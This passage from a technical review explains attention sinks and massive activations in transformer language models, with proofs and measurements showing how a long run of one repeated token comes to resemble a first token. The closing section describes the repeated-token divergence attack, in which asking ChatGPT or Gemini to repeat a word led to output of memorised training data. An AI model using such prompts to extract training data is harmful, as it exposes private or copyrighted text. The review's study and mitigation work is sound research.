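The exact shares are not reliable. In Mistral, the remaining share was reportedly at least about 50% in every layer, which is inconsistent with an overall share of 12% computed from the same data. All three calculations put Qwen lowest, but the reason is also uncertain. Ruscio and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to its version of RoPE, and a rise across Mistral's layers to sliding-window attention, which limits how far back tokens can attend. But the three models differ in many other ways, and the texts were only 256 tokens long, too short for a window of thousands of tokens to exclude anything.

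Their explanation of the mask's contribution has a further problem. They point out that the softmax denominator for the $i$-th token has $i$ terms, so it depends on absolute position. But they predicted the scores before the softmax, which softmax denominators can affect only through the outputs of earlier layers. Removing the mask also lets the first token attend to later ones, so it no longer attends only to itself. The experiment therefore supports the view that RoPE models get much of their position information from the mask, but it does not show which effect of the mask is responsible.

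Some of the information in the residual stream comes from the first token. Without the mask, replacing the BOS embedding in Llama-3.2-3B with a random token's embedding reduced the remaining improvement for the first five tokens by 40%. Qwen-2.5-3B has no BOS token, so its first token varies. In two of its layer-5 heads, the identity of that token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the head's output. The sink's hidden state can therefore be almost constant and still contain information about which token came first.

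Ruscio and colleagues describe sinks as anchored to a token rather than a position. When they moved the BOS token to position 8 (counting from zero), the head that attended to it most gave it 92% of its attention on average in Llama-3.2-1B and 94% in Mistral. When they replaced BOS at the start of the text with a random token, the head that attended most to that position gave it less than 5% of its attention on average in Llama.

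This last result conflicts with most other evidence on Llama. Kiya and colleagues found a strong first-position sink in Llama-3.2-3B without a BOS token. Even in Ruscio and colleagues' own test, when the BOS token was moved, the ordinary token now at the start of Llama's text still received 59%. Their description fits Mistral better, because its sink depends much more on the BOS token.

### A checklist for a new model

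Four features of a new model show where to begin, and an intervention can test each one.

| Feature | What to look for | Test | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | Vectors added to the embeddings, or an encoding that acts only inside attention | Swap the first position vector with a later one. If there are no such vectors, force a later token to attend only to itself in the early layers. | The sink moves with the vector, or a new sink forms at the later token |
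| Query bias | A learned constant in the queries | Set it to zero in every layer | Attention to the first token falls |
| Normalisation | RMSNorm before blocks, after them or both, or a different function | Zero the key-matrix columns for the first token's largest coordinates, then the same number of random columns | Only the first change weakens the sink |
| BOS token | Whether the model normally receives one | Remove it, then move it to a later position | The sink disappears, stays at the start or follows the token |

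The tests should use texts of the same length and count attention only from later tokens, since early tokens have few others to attend to. If the model has no query bias, researchers could subtract each head's average query before RoPE rotates it. This would show whether the average query plays the same role, though it might also remove information the head uses for other purposes.

If one of these changes weakens the sink, the changed component contributes to it, but the rest of the circuit may still differ from the one in GPT-2 or Llama-2. The circuits match only if their components also work in the same order. In a circuit like GPT-2's, for example, swapping the first position vector with a later one should move the extreme coordinates as well as the attention. In a circuit like Llama-2's, forcing a later token to attend only to itself should activate the sink neurons that produce the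 massive activations.

### Whether position vectors protect against repeated tokens

Because of their position encoding, GPT-2-style models should be less likely than RoPE models to treat a repeated token as the first one. If a text consists of one token repeated many times, a RoPE model starts with the same vector at every position. GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each copy, so its starting vectors differ, and only the first, once transformed, lines up with the query bias. Yona and colleagues' proof that repeated tokens come to resemble a first token applies only to position encodings that act on queries and keys alone, so it does not cover GPT-2.

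The available tests support the prediction. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, repetition removed the first-position sink from three RoPE models, but GPT2-XL kept a sink score of 62%. GPT2-XL scored 77% on ordinary text and 70% on random tokens, so repetition weakens its sink only slightly more than random tokens do.

The RoPE models differ from GPT2-XL in more than position encoding, so a second experiment by Gu and colleagues is more informative. They swapped GPT2-XL's first position vector with the fifth, again using a single repeated token as input, so token content could not explain any change in the scores. The first position's score fell to 1.4%, and the fifth position's rose to 57.6%. When they instead copied the fifth vector into the first position, leaving no token with the original first vector, the first position scored 0.2% and the fifth scored zero.

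*Attention Needs to Focus* reports the same contrast in attention maps, where GPT-2 keeps its sink on repeated tokens and Llama 2 loses it. Bloom, an open multilingual model, also loses its sink. Its position encoding, ALiBi, only lowers attention scores with distance. OpenAI's GPT-OSS keeps its sink, like GPT-2, but the paper attributes this to learned biases in the softmax denominator. So a sink that survives repetition doesn't by itself show that a model relies on position vectors.

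These experiments measure attention to the first position, which is only indirect evidence about the later copies. A first-position score of zero could mean that every copy has become a sink or that none has. A direct test in the smallest GPT-2 would measure coordinates 138, 378 and 447 at every position in a long run of one token. If the prediction is right, their values should be extreme only at the first position. Gu and colleagues' small models would allow a cleaner comparison, because they share a design and differ only in position encoding. On repeated input, the models with position vectors should keep massive activations at the first token alone, while the RoPE model should develop them at every copy.

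## Why a repeated token comes to resemble a first token

An attention head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector. In a long run of one token, each later copy therefore gets almost the same attention output as a first token, which attends only to itself. The match is exact if nothing comes before the run, and when a BOS token or other text does, it improves as the run gets longer. This requires a position encoding that acts only on queries and keys, as RoPE does.

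### One token with nothing before it

Gu and colleagues prove the exact case. Suppose the whole input is $T$ copies of one token. All the copies start with the same hidden state, so in layer 0 they all have the same value vector $v$. RoPE can make the attention weights uneven, but they still sum to one:

$$o_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v = W_O\, v$$

This is also the first token's output. The MLP processes each token separately, so it gives every copy the same update. The copies then enter layer 1 with identical hidden states, and the argument repeats:

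$$h_1^{(l)} = h_2^{(l)} = \dots = h_T^{(l)} \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

The length of the run makes no difference here because even the second copy matches the first. Nearly every token in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary develops massive activations in the first position, so every copy in this input must develop them too.

This helps explain why the first-position sink score falls to zero in Llama and Mistral. Apart from RoPE, all the keys are the same, so the copies divide the attention among themselves. Without any position encoding, each copy would receive exactly $1/t$ of the $t$-th token's attention. For RoPE, Gu and colleagues prove an upper limit:

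$$a_{ti} \le \frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi} + t - 1}$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest possible magnitude of a score. The limit falls to zero as the run grows, but it is weak for the 64-token texts they recommend for measuring sinks. For the 64th token, it guarantees a weight below 0.3 only if $\xi$ is below about 1.65. So although the proof establishes that the copies are identical, RoPE could still strongly favour some distances in a short run.

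Kiya and colleagues tested this case with runs of 64 tokens and no BOS token. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position and attention was spread across the run. They then inserted one different token in first, second or third place. The sink and massive activations stayed at the start of the text, extending no further than the different token, and subsided in the copies after it. This happened consistently in three of their five models. In Mistral-7B v0.3 and Pythia-1B, the effect was weaker on average and depended on which tokens they used. A single different token can therefore be enough to suppress massive activations in about 60 later copies.

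### How a long run dilutes the prefix

Yona and colleagues consider $k$ fixed prefix tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token. Let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be the prefix tokens' value vectors and $v$ the copies' value vector. If the last copy gives the prefix a total weight of $p = \sum_{j \le k} a_j$, the average of the values in the first attention layer is

$$\bar v = \sum_{j \le k} a_j v_j + (1-p)\,v$$

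The same token on its own would give $v$. The difference between them is

$$\bar v - v = \sum_{j \le k} a_j (v_j - v), \qquad \|\bar v - v\| \le 2rp$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector. It makes no difference how the last copy divides the remaining attention among the copies, because they all have the same value. Only the prefix's total weight matters.

That weight shrinks because of a property of softmax that Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call dispersion. Let $m$ and $M$ be the lowest and highest scores, and let $\delta = M - m$. Each weight has a numerator between $e^m$ and $e^M$. Its denominator has $n+k$ terms within the same limits, so

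$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n+k} \le a_j \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n+k}$$

If $\delta$ stays bounded as the text grows, every weight must approach zero. Veličković and colleagues show that $\delta$ stays bounded in every layer. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its initial vectors lie in a bounded region. Later layers apply continuous functions and take averages, which keep the vectors within some bounded region no matter how many tokens there are.

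They demonstrated dispersion with a small network with one attention head. They trained it to find the largest item in a set of at most 16 and report which of ten classes that item belonged to. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 70.1% with 512 and 12.4% with 16,384, which is close to guessing.

Combining dispersion with the previous inequality gives the one-layer bound of Yona and colleagues:

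$$\|\bar v - v\| \le \frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Ten times as many copies make the bound ten times smaller. The residual stream adds nothing to the difference, because the last copy and the lone token start with the same embedding. The MLP can enlarge the difference, but only up to a fixed factor. (The proof assumes that the MLP is Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in its output is never more than some constant times the change in its input.)

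### How many copies it takes

The constant $e^\delta$ makes a large practical difference. Suppose there is one prefix token, whose score exceeds each copy's score by $g$. Ignoring the effects of RoPE, the prefix token's weight is

$$p = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n}$$

| Gap $g$ | Weight after 10 copies | After 100 | After 1,000 | Copies needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 |
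| 2 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 148 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 22,026 |

After 1,000 copies, the prefix has almost no influence if the gap is 2, but it still dominates if the gap is 10. The number of copies needed to outweigh the prefix grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra point in the gap.

Gaps are probably small in the first layer, because the BOS token has no massive activations yet and its key does not match other tokens' queries unusually well, so convergence should come early there. The "other token detectors" in Llama-2-7B counteract this somewhat, because they favour the prefix over identical copies. But even a gap of 3 would leave the prefix with only 2% of the attention weight after 1,000 copies.

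After the amplifying layer, the gap can be much larger. For a head to put 80% of its attention on the BOS token when there are 1,000 other tokens with equal scores, the gap must be about 8.3. If gaps this large persisted in later layers, it would take many thousands of copies to make the prefix's effect on those layers negligible.

But the gap can shrink because the copies change. If the early layers have made the copies similar enough to a first token, the sink neurons in layer 1 enlarge them too. Their keys then match the queries about as well as the BOS token's key does, and a few hundred enlarged copies could take most of the attention away from the BOS token. The critical number of copies may therefore depend mainly on the attention blocks before the amplifying MLP, where gaps are smaller.

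### From one layer to the whole network

Yona and colleagues extend their bound to any number of layers by induction. They suppose that after some layer, the last copy's hidden state differs from the lone token's by at most $\varepsilon_n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The next layer is Lipschitz continuous, so they conclude that the difference after that layer is at most a constant times $\varepsilon_n$.

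This step leaves out the earlier copies. The next layer's attention block reads the hidden states of the whole text, but $\varepsilon_n$ measures only the last one. The first copy after the prefix attends to few other copies that could dilute the prefix, and the causal mask stops later copies from changing it, so its hidden state never converges, however long the run becomes. From layer 1 onwards, the copies no longer share one value vector, so the averaging argument doesn't apply.

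The conclusion still holds, because dispersion also reduces the influence of these early copies. For any small tolerance $\eta$, there is some number $N$ such that every copy after the $N$-th has a hidden state within $\eta$ of the lone token's. The prefix and the first $N$ copies are the only exceptions. Their number is fixed, so their total weight shrinks as the run grows. The difference in the averaged values is then at most

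$$\frac{2r(k+N)\,e^{\delta}}{n} + c\,\eta$$

where $c$ is a constant that converts differences in hidden states into differences in values. A long enough run makes the fraction as small as desired, and $\eta$ can be any positive number, so the difference approaches zero. The early copies do slow convergence a little. If the $m$-th copy has an error of about $1/m$, the errors of $n$ copies add up to about $\ln n$. The bound for the second layer therefore shrinks like $(\ln n)/n$, and each further layer can add another factor of $\ln n$.

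*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of averaging in a more general proof. The input is a fixed prefix, followed by a block of one or more tokens repeated many times, then a fixed suffix. The paper proves that the hidden state of each suffix token converges as the number of repetitions grows. The induction requires only that the blocks approach a repeating pattern, so the early blocks need not have converged.

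A repeated block of different tokens poses a problem that a single repeated token does not, because the tokens' values differ and a head's output depends on how it divides its attention among them. With RoPE, this division depends on distance, and the scores keep oscillating however far apart the tokens are. Hu and colleagues show that these oscillations have a finite number of fixed frequencies, so their averages over a long run still converge. The proof assumes bounded hidden states and an infinite context window.

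*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) reaches a related result. In its long-context limit, the last token's hidden state depends only on that token, at any depth. This does not show that the token resembles a first token, because a hidden state can be a fixed function of the current token and still differ from the one the token would have on its own.

None of these limits gives a useful threshold for a real model. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ on about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B, but reached 32.74 in one Gemma 7B head. When $\delta$ is 5.69, their bound guarantees that every weight is below 1% only after about 30,000 tokens. When it is 32.74, the same guarantee requires more than 10 quadrillion tokens. A bound for the whole network is weaker still, because the constants multiply from layer to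 layer. Real models can converge much sooner, but the point at which they do has to be measured.

### Why two run lengths can look the same much earlier

The theorem of Yona and colleagues builds on a result by Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) in *Transformers need glasses!*. They compare a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token, and prove that the two final hidden states become arbitrarily close as the text grows. They call this representational collapse. Models store numbers with limited precision, so at some length the two states become indistinguishable. The model must then give both texts the same answer, so it cannot count exactly.

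The collapse appeared in Gemma 7B when the model was asked to count the ones in a string of ones. Once the string had about 50 digits, adding another changed the final hidden state by an amount close to the limit of machine precision. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states well apart.

These 50 digits do not estimate when copies start to resemble a first token. In the example with a gap of 10, the prefix's weight is 0.95657 after 1,000 copies and 0.95653 after 1,001, so the two outputs are almost the same even though the prefix still dominates both. In general, values at neighbouring lengths can keep getting closer without approaching a limit, as $\ln n$ and $\ln(n+1)$ do. Yona and colleagues also give the limit, which is the hidden state of the token on its own.

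They also need a weaker assumption about position. For a single repeated token, the effect of position on attention only has to be bounded. Barbero, Banino and colleagues assume that position information decays to zero with distance, and acknowledge that this may not always be true of RoPE.

Failures on short runs can have other causes. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that models can miscount ten repeated words while representing the correct count internally. It traces the error to an MLP block that produces the same wrong answer whatever the length of the run. A wrong count is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states have collapsed.

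### How position could keep the copies apart

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) explains that position can affect an attention output by changing either the weights or the values. In a run of identical values, changing the weights has no effect. The paper proves that certain models cannot reliably copy repeated text at finite precision if they encode position only as a bias on attention scores that is constant beyond some distance. It also constructs a two-layer model that succeeds by making the values depend on position. GPT-2's position vectors can distinguish copies of a token in the same way.

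Sliding-window attention is a less promising remedy for collapse, though Barbero, Banino and colleagues suggest it because it stops attention from spreading over ever more tokens. In a run longer than the window, late copies can no longer attend to the prefix, so their attention output in layer 0 is exactly that of a lone token. For the match to stay exact, the run must be one window longer for each further layer. If every layer had a window, a long enough finite run would make late copies match a lone token exactly throughout the model.

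### From resemblance to a sink

The convergence theorem applies to any network of this design, including one with random weights and no attention sink, so it cannot show which neurons are the sink neurons or why a lone token activates them. Both depend on what the model learned in training.

A copy also doesn't have to match a first token exactly to become a sink. Suppose a cosine of 0.5 with the trigger direction produces a massive activation of 2,600. By the quadratic formula, a cosine of 0.45 would still produce about 2,100. The two hidden states differ by about 500, but RMSNorm turns them into nearly the same vector, so later heads would process them almost identically. The distance between hidden states can therefore be misleading, and the sink neurons' activations are a better measure of whether repetition has triggered the circuit.

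The last hidden state determines the next-token prediction, so the theorem implies that after enough copies of "poem", the model should make roughly the same prediction as after a single "poem". That prediction could still be another "poem". Once the model writes a different token, the text is no longer a run of one token and the theorem no longer applies.

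## Testing the circuit on repeated input

The convergence theorem implies that the end of a long enough run of one token will resemble a first token, but it does not specify how long the run must be. Researchers can measure this length in any model with public weights. In the four models that Yona and colleagues tested, attention sinks appeared after about 450 to 4,000 copies. When nothing comes before the run, a few copies are enough, but the usual sink score then falls to zero even though the effect is present.

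### How the test works

The test begins with a prefix, such as the BOS token and a few words, followed by a repeated token. The researcher then adds more copies of the token and records the norm of the last copy's hidden state after the amplifying layer, the activation of the sink neurons, and the attention that the copies receive in later layers. The researcher compares these measurements with those for the BOS token, where the circuit is fully active, and for ordinary text, where it is not. For ordinary text, Yona and colleagues used Tiny Shakespeare, a small text file often used in toy language-modelling experiments.

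A single pass over the longest run also gives the results for every shorter run, because the causal mask prevents each copy from attending to later ones. For example, the 300th copy has the same hidden state in a run of 300 as in a run of 4,000.

The comparison with ordinary text is essential because a large norm means different things in different models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that all tokens in Gemma 7B start with very large norms. The BOS token stands out because the other tokens' norms shrink. In such a model, the ratio of a copy's norm to an ordinary token's would be more informative than the copy's norm alone.

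Sink neuron activation is the most direct of the three measurements. On ordinary text, only the first token strongly activates neuron 7890 in Llama-2-7B. If repetition triggers the same circuit, later copies of a repeated token should activate this neuron too. Yona and colleagues report that they do, although most of their published measurements are of the norm.

### How many copies it takes

Yona and colleagues began by comparing the first attention layer's output in Llama-2-7B for a single token with nothing before it and for the same token at the end of a run of copies. The run followed the BOS token and a short prefix. For the four tokens they tried, the two outputs converged within 500 copies.

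Creating a sink took about twice as many copies. The norm after layer 1 rose as the run grew, until it was similar to the BOS token's. The extra copies may be necessary because the sink neurons come after a second attention block, where the prefix must also lose its influence. The table lists the number of copies for all four models.

| Model | Amplifying layer | Copies needed | Natural logarithm of the number |
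|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | 2 | 450 | 6.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1 | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1 | 1,200 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 1 | 4,000 | 8.3 |

The logarithms show that the models may be more alike than the raw numbers suggest. If one prefix token scores $g$ higher than each copy, the number of copies needed to bring its weight down to a share $p$ is

$$n = e^g\,\frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \ln n + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

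If the sink forms when the prefix token's weight falls to half, the second term is zero and the last column gives the gap for each model. If the weight has to fall to 5%, every gap is about 2.9 lower. In both cases, a difference of 2.2 in the gap means that Llama-3 needs nine times as many copies as Llama-1. This calculation treats a whole network as one attention head, so it is only a rough guide.

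In these four models, a deeper amplifying layer does not go with a longer run. Llama-1 has the deepest amplifying layer and needs the fewest copies. A deeper layer might be expected to need more, since the prefix can influence the copies through more attention blocks.

The numbers are best read as orders of magnitude, because Yona and colleagues give only one per model, and the true number probably depends on the prefix and on which token is repeated. Two of the models are instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from the table whether the differences between models come from the original training or from later tuning.

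### Switching off the sink neurons

The ablation that identified the sink neurons in Llama-2-7B used 1,200 repeats of six tokens. Switching off the corresponding neurons in Llama-1, Llama-3 and Mistral also reduced the norms of the BOS token and the repeated tokens.

The drop in the repeated tokens' norms is partly guaranteed, because Yona and colleagues used it to decide which candidates to call sink neurons. The stronger evidence is that they had chosen the candidates based only on how much each contributed to the BOS token, which did not guarantee that any would matter for hundreds of copies of an ordinary word. One or two neurons per model were enough to produce the effect.

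The ablation would be more convincing with a measurement of how much attention the repeated tokens receive afterwards. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layer would be a useful control.

### Tokens that never become sinks

Repetition does not turn every token into a sink. Yona and colleagues found that three of the six tokens in the ablation experiment ("Another", "bit" and "dust") did not become sinks when repeated in Llama-2-7B. They say that other factors must be involved but do not identify them.

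These tokens can probably activate the circuit. All three are common English words, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found only a few tokens that do not develop massive activations in first position, mostly rare characters.

More plausibly, the prefix keeps its influence over these tokens for longer. Different heads in the first layer mark different tokens as first, so the gap between the prefix and the copies could vary from token to token. Llama-2 can process at most 4,096 tokens, and with a gap above about 8.3, a single prefix token would still have more than half the weight at the end of a run that long. The convergence theorem could therefore hold for a repeated token that never becomes a sink in practice.

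Removing the prefix, so that the text starts with the run of "dust", would test whether the gap is the reason. If it is, every copy of "dust" should develop massive activations. If the copies still have ordinary norms, the token itself must be the reason.

### Runs of different tokens

Yona and colleagues found that in Llama-2, a run of different tokens can also produce unusually large norms after layer 1 if the tokens all depend on the same first-layer head. In such a run, the head has mostly these tokens to copy, which could make it mistakenly mark later tokens as first.

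The evidence for this is weaker than for exact repetition. Yona and colleagues report norms for two pairs of tokens, all between 14 and 19, and describe them as far above those of any other token except BOS. However, massive activations in Llama-2-7B can reach about 2,600. Unless the reported norms are on a different scale, the pairs may have activated the sink neurons only weakly.

If a pair comes at the start of a text, its first token should activate the neurons anyway, so only the second token's norm is evidence of a mistake. A larger test could compare many groups of tokens that share a head with groups of equally common tokens that do not. Yona and colleagues did not measure how often such runs succeed.

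### Why a sink needs ordinary tokens around it

Kiya and colleagues tested runs of 64 identical tokens without a prefix. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position had massive activations, but the first position's sink score was exactly 0. The other four models also scored 0. Each score is an average over 100 runs, each repeating a randomly chosen token.

The score is 0 because the copies all have the same sink-like key and split the attention. For example, suppose a text contains 100 ordinary tokens, each with an attention score of 0, and some enlarged tokens, each with a score of 5.

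| Enlarged tokens | Attention to each one | Attention to all of them | Attention to the 100 ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 9.4% | 94% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.07% |

An enlarged token receives 148 times as much attention as an ordinary one in every row. As the number of enlarged tokens grows, together they receive nearly all the attention, but each one's share shrinks until none would count as a sink. A sink score of 0 can therefore mean that no token is enlarged or that too many are, and only the norms or the sink neurons can show which.

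This helps reconcile the two sets of results. Yona and colleagues averaged attention over all heads in layers 2, 3, 17 and 31 of Llama-2-7B. Repeated copies of "the" received much more attention than the other tokens in the same text, as we would expect from the table. The sink score instead compares the attention each copy receives with a fixed threshold, and a copy can fall short of that threshold even when it receives far more attention than ordinary tokens.

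Yona and colleagues also say that the copies receive attention comparable to what the first token of a normal sentence receives. In a long run, this cannot be true of the attention weights after the softmax, because they sum to 1, so at most three tokens can each receive 30% of a given token's attention. It could be true of the scores before the softmax, which have no fixed sum.

### Adding one different token

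The table gives the first position's sink score, at the standard threshold of 0.3, when Kiya and colleagues put one different token in the first, second or third place. For comparison, it includes their scores for ordinary text without a BOS token.

| Model | Ordinary text | Uniform run | Different token first | Different token second | Different token third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 0% | 78% | 80% | 68% |
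| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 0% | 77% | 80% | 69% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 0% | 55% | 54% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 3.4% | 0% | 15% | 16% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

In the two Llama models, one different token in the repeated input restores most of the attention sink, because the copies after it no longer resemble a first token and the token in the first position again has ordinary tokens around it.

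The scores are lower when the different token is third because the first two tokens are then identical. Both resemble a first token, so both act as sinks and share the attention. If they split all the attention equally, the first position would average 0.51 over the 64 tokens.

The sharing is obvious at a stricter threshold of 0.5, where moving the different token from second to third place lowers the score from 67% to 1.8% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 65% to 8.4% in Llama-2-7B. A second sink therefore halves the first one's share, and the same process spreads attention across a uniform run.

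Kiya and colleagues describe the results for Mistral and Pythia as weak, but comparison with ordinary text shows that only Pythia is an exception. Mistral has almost no first-position sink without its BOS token, and its sink is stronger in the run with a different token. Pythia has a strong sink on ordinary text and almost none here.

### How short runs can mislead

The length of the run affects the sink score even when attention is perfectly even. The first token gives all its attention to itself, the second gives it half, the third a third, and so on. Over $T$ tokens, the first position's average is

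$$\bar a_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{i}$$

If a head spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens, the first token receives an average attention weight of 0.21 in a 16-token run and 0.07 in a 64-token run. With a threshold of 0.2, every such head therefore appears to have a sink in the 16-token run.

Kiya and colleagues found this false sink. With 16 identical tokens and a threshold of 0.2, the first position scored between 75% and 96% in all five models. Raising the threshold to 0.3 brought every score below 1%, as did doubling the length to 32 tokens. Gu and colleagues chose the 0.3 threshold partly because it is less sensitive to length than stricter ones. At 0.3, perfectly uniform attention still produces a false sink in texts of nine tokens or fewer.

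The next table shows how the scores change with length. The last three columns are for runs that begin with a different token, at a threshold of 0.3.

| Length | Average under even attention | Uniform run in Llama-2-7B, threshold 0.2 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.21 | 96% | 89% | 67% | 62% |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0% | 82% | 28% | 8.7% |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0% | 78% | 15% | 0.6% |
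| 128 | 0.04 | 0% | 75% | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 0.02 | 0% | 73% | 3.9% | 0.2% |

In Pythia, one different token appears to restore the sink when the input is 16 tokens long, but to have almost no effect at 64. Some of this decline must come from the way the score works. But when Kiya and colleagues created a sink in ordinary text by forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself, that sink's score fell only from 60% to 33% in Pythia and from 18% to 14% in Mistral as the text grew from 32 to 256 tokens. The scores in the table fall much faster over the same range, so length alone is unlikely to explain them.

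The convergence theorem suggests another explanation. In Pythia and Mistral, the different token may lose its influence over the copies after only a few dozen tokens. Later copies would then resemble a first token again and take attention from the actual first token. In Llama-2-7B, the score is still 73% at 256 tokens, which fits the finding that this model needs about 1,000 copies for this to happen.

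Some of Kiya and colleagues' attention maps for Pythia are also consistent with this explanation. In runs of only seven tokens, the different token and the one after it received less attention than the copies. Plotting the norm of every copy in the longer runs would settle the question. If the explanation is right, the norms in Pythia should be small just after the different token and then rise again.

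Researchers can reduce the effect of text length on the score by counting attention only from the last few tokens. If the last of 64 tokens spread its attention evenly, the first position would receive only 1.6%, so a short text raising the average could not explain a score above 30% at that token.

### Queries, keys and values in a run

*Attention Needs to Focus* measured the norms of the query, key and value vectors inside the attention heads. It compared an ordinary text of 15 tokens with 15 copies of one token in Qwen3-4B, which uses RoPE, and Bloom, which uses ALiBi. The table gives the results.

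| Vector | First token of ordinary text | Later tokens of ordinary text | Every copy in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B query | 1.46 | 6.1–8.2 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-4B key | 3.07 | 4.4–5.8 | 3.05–3.07 |
| Qwen3-4B value | 0.46 | 2.6–4.8 | 0.46 |
| Bloom query | 6.12 | 7.5–9.3 | 6.10 |
| Bloom key | 13.0 | 13.5–15.7 | 13.0 |
| Bloom value | 0.15 | 5.0–8.8 | 0.13 |

All 15 copies have almost the same norms as the first token of the ordinary text, even though the two texts begin with different words. This is expected if massive activations have replaced most of the information about the word. The copies in Qwen3-4B differ from one another by less than 1%. These differences probably come from rounding, since Gu and colleagues proved that the copies would be identical in exact arithmetic.

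The copies' small value vectors matter most for what the heads do. In Qwen3-4B, a copy's value vector is roughly 6 to 10 times shorter than an ordinary later token's, and in Bloom it is roughly 40 to 70 times shorter. A head that attends to the copies therefore adds very little to the residual stream, however it divides its attention among them.

These figures come from runs with no prefix, using one short text and one repeated token in each model. The copies reach the same state as a first token under two different position encodings, but the figures don't measure how many copies would be needed after a BOS token.

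### Newer models

Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, both released in 2025, are the newest models in these repetition experiments. *Attention Needs to Focus* reports that GPT-OSS keeps its sink on repeated tokens and attributes this to a learned bias in each head's softmax denominator.

A short calculation shows how this can work. Suppose that every copy in a run has the same attention score $s$ and that the head's bias is $b$. The attention output of the $t$-th copy is then

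$$o_t = \frac{t\,e^s}{t\,e^s + e^b}\;W_O\,v$$

The weights on the copies no longer sum to one. If $s$ and $b$ are equal, the first copy's output is half of $W_O v$, the second's is two thirds, and the 100th's is 99%. The first attention block turns the copies' identical vectors into different ones, so the proof that they stay identical does not apply.

The convergence theorem also fails for GPT-OSS. In other models, a longer run makes the last copy's representation more like that of a single token. In this calculation, the attention output for a single token is half of $W_O v$, and a longer run moves the last copy's output away from that value. GPT-OSS may therefore be able to distinguish the first copy from the rest without position vectors like GPT-2's.

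Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS still develops massive activations at the BOS token, despite its learned bias. The calculation predicts that when nothing precedes the run, the first copy will differ most from the later ones. Measuring the norm at each position would show whether only that copy has massive activations.

For other recent models, researchers already know which neurons to record. Mao and colleagues traced the massive activations in Ministral-3-3B, a Mistral model from December 2025, mainly to neurons 0 and 2 in layer 2, and those in Alibaba's QwQ-32B mainly to neurons 11696 and 1368 in layer 4. They tested only random and ordinary text, but the same neurons should respond to repetition if these models work like Llama-2.

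One could also check the inputs to those neurons. In both models, the first token has an unusually low value in one coordinate (2 in Ministral and 4626 in QwQ). As more copies of a token are added after a BOS token, the last copy's value in that coordinate should fall towards the first token's value before the neurons activate.

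## Linking the disturbed circuit to wrong output

There is strong evidence that long runs of one token activate the sink neurons. The evidence is much weaker that this activation causes repeated-token divergence, a fault in which a model leaves its task and writes unrelated text, or that the unrelated text comes from the training data. Researchers have published only a few outputs from a model with and without active sink neurons.

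### Divergence in deployed models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that repetition could make OpenAI's ChatGPT emit training data. About a week later, ChatGPT was flagging requests for endless repetition as violations of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. Neowin noted in *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms* that the written terms prohibited automated data extraction but not repetition. Flagging requests does not repair a model, so this change doesn't show whether the underlying fault remained.

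Later models diverge too. Google tested its Gemini models with 3,750 inputs, 30 for each of 125 single-token characters, and published the results in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite models diverged about 69% of the time, and the 2.5 models about 59%. The 2.5 models did not necessarily repeat the character correctly in the other 41% of cases, because models that did not diverge had often refused or misunderstood the request.

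About 0.2% of the diverged text matched training data, and much of that was boilerplate code or web content. If the 2.5 family received all 3,750 inputs and the 0.2% is a share of outputs, about 2,200 outputs diverged and four or five of them contained memorised text. Divergence alone therefore does not show that a model leaks training data. The Gemini 2.5 models date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

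Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) found in *Retracing the Past* that 78% of 500 repetition inputs made Llama-2-70B stop repeating, and that a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty came before any memorised text. These results cannot show whether sink neurons cause the behaviour.

### What the published outputs show

Yona and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about the cause. They wrote a patch that keeps a sink neuron from responding strongly to any token after the first, then ran Llama-1 with and without the patch on two inputs, each a different repeated word. They report that the model diverged on both inputs and that the patch mitigated the problem.

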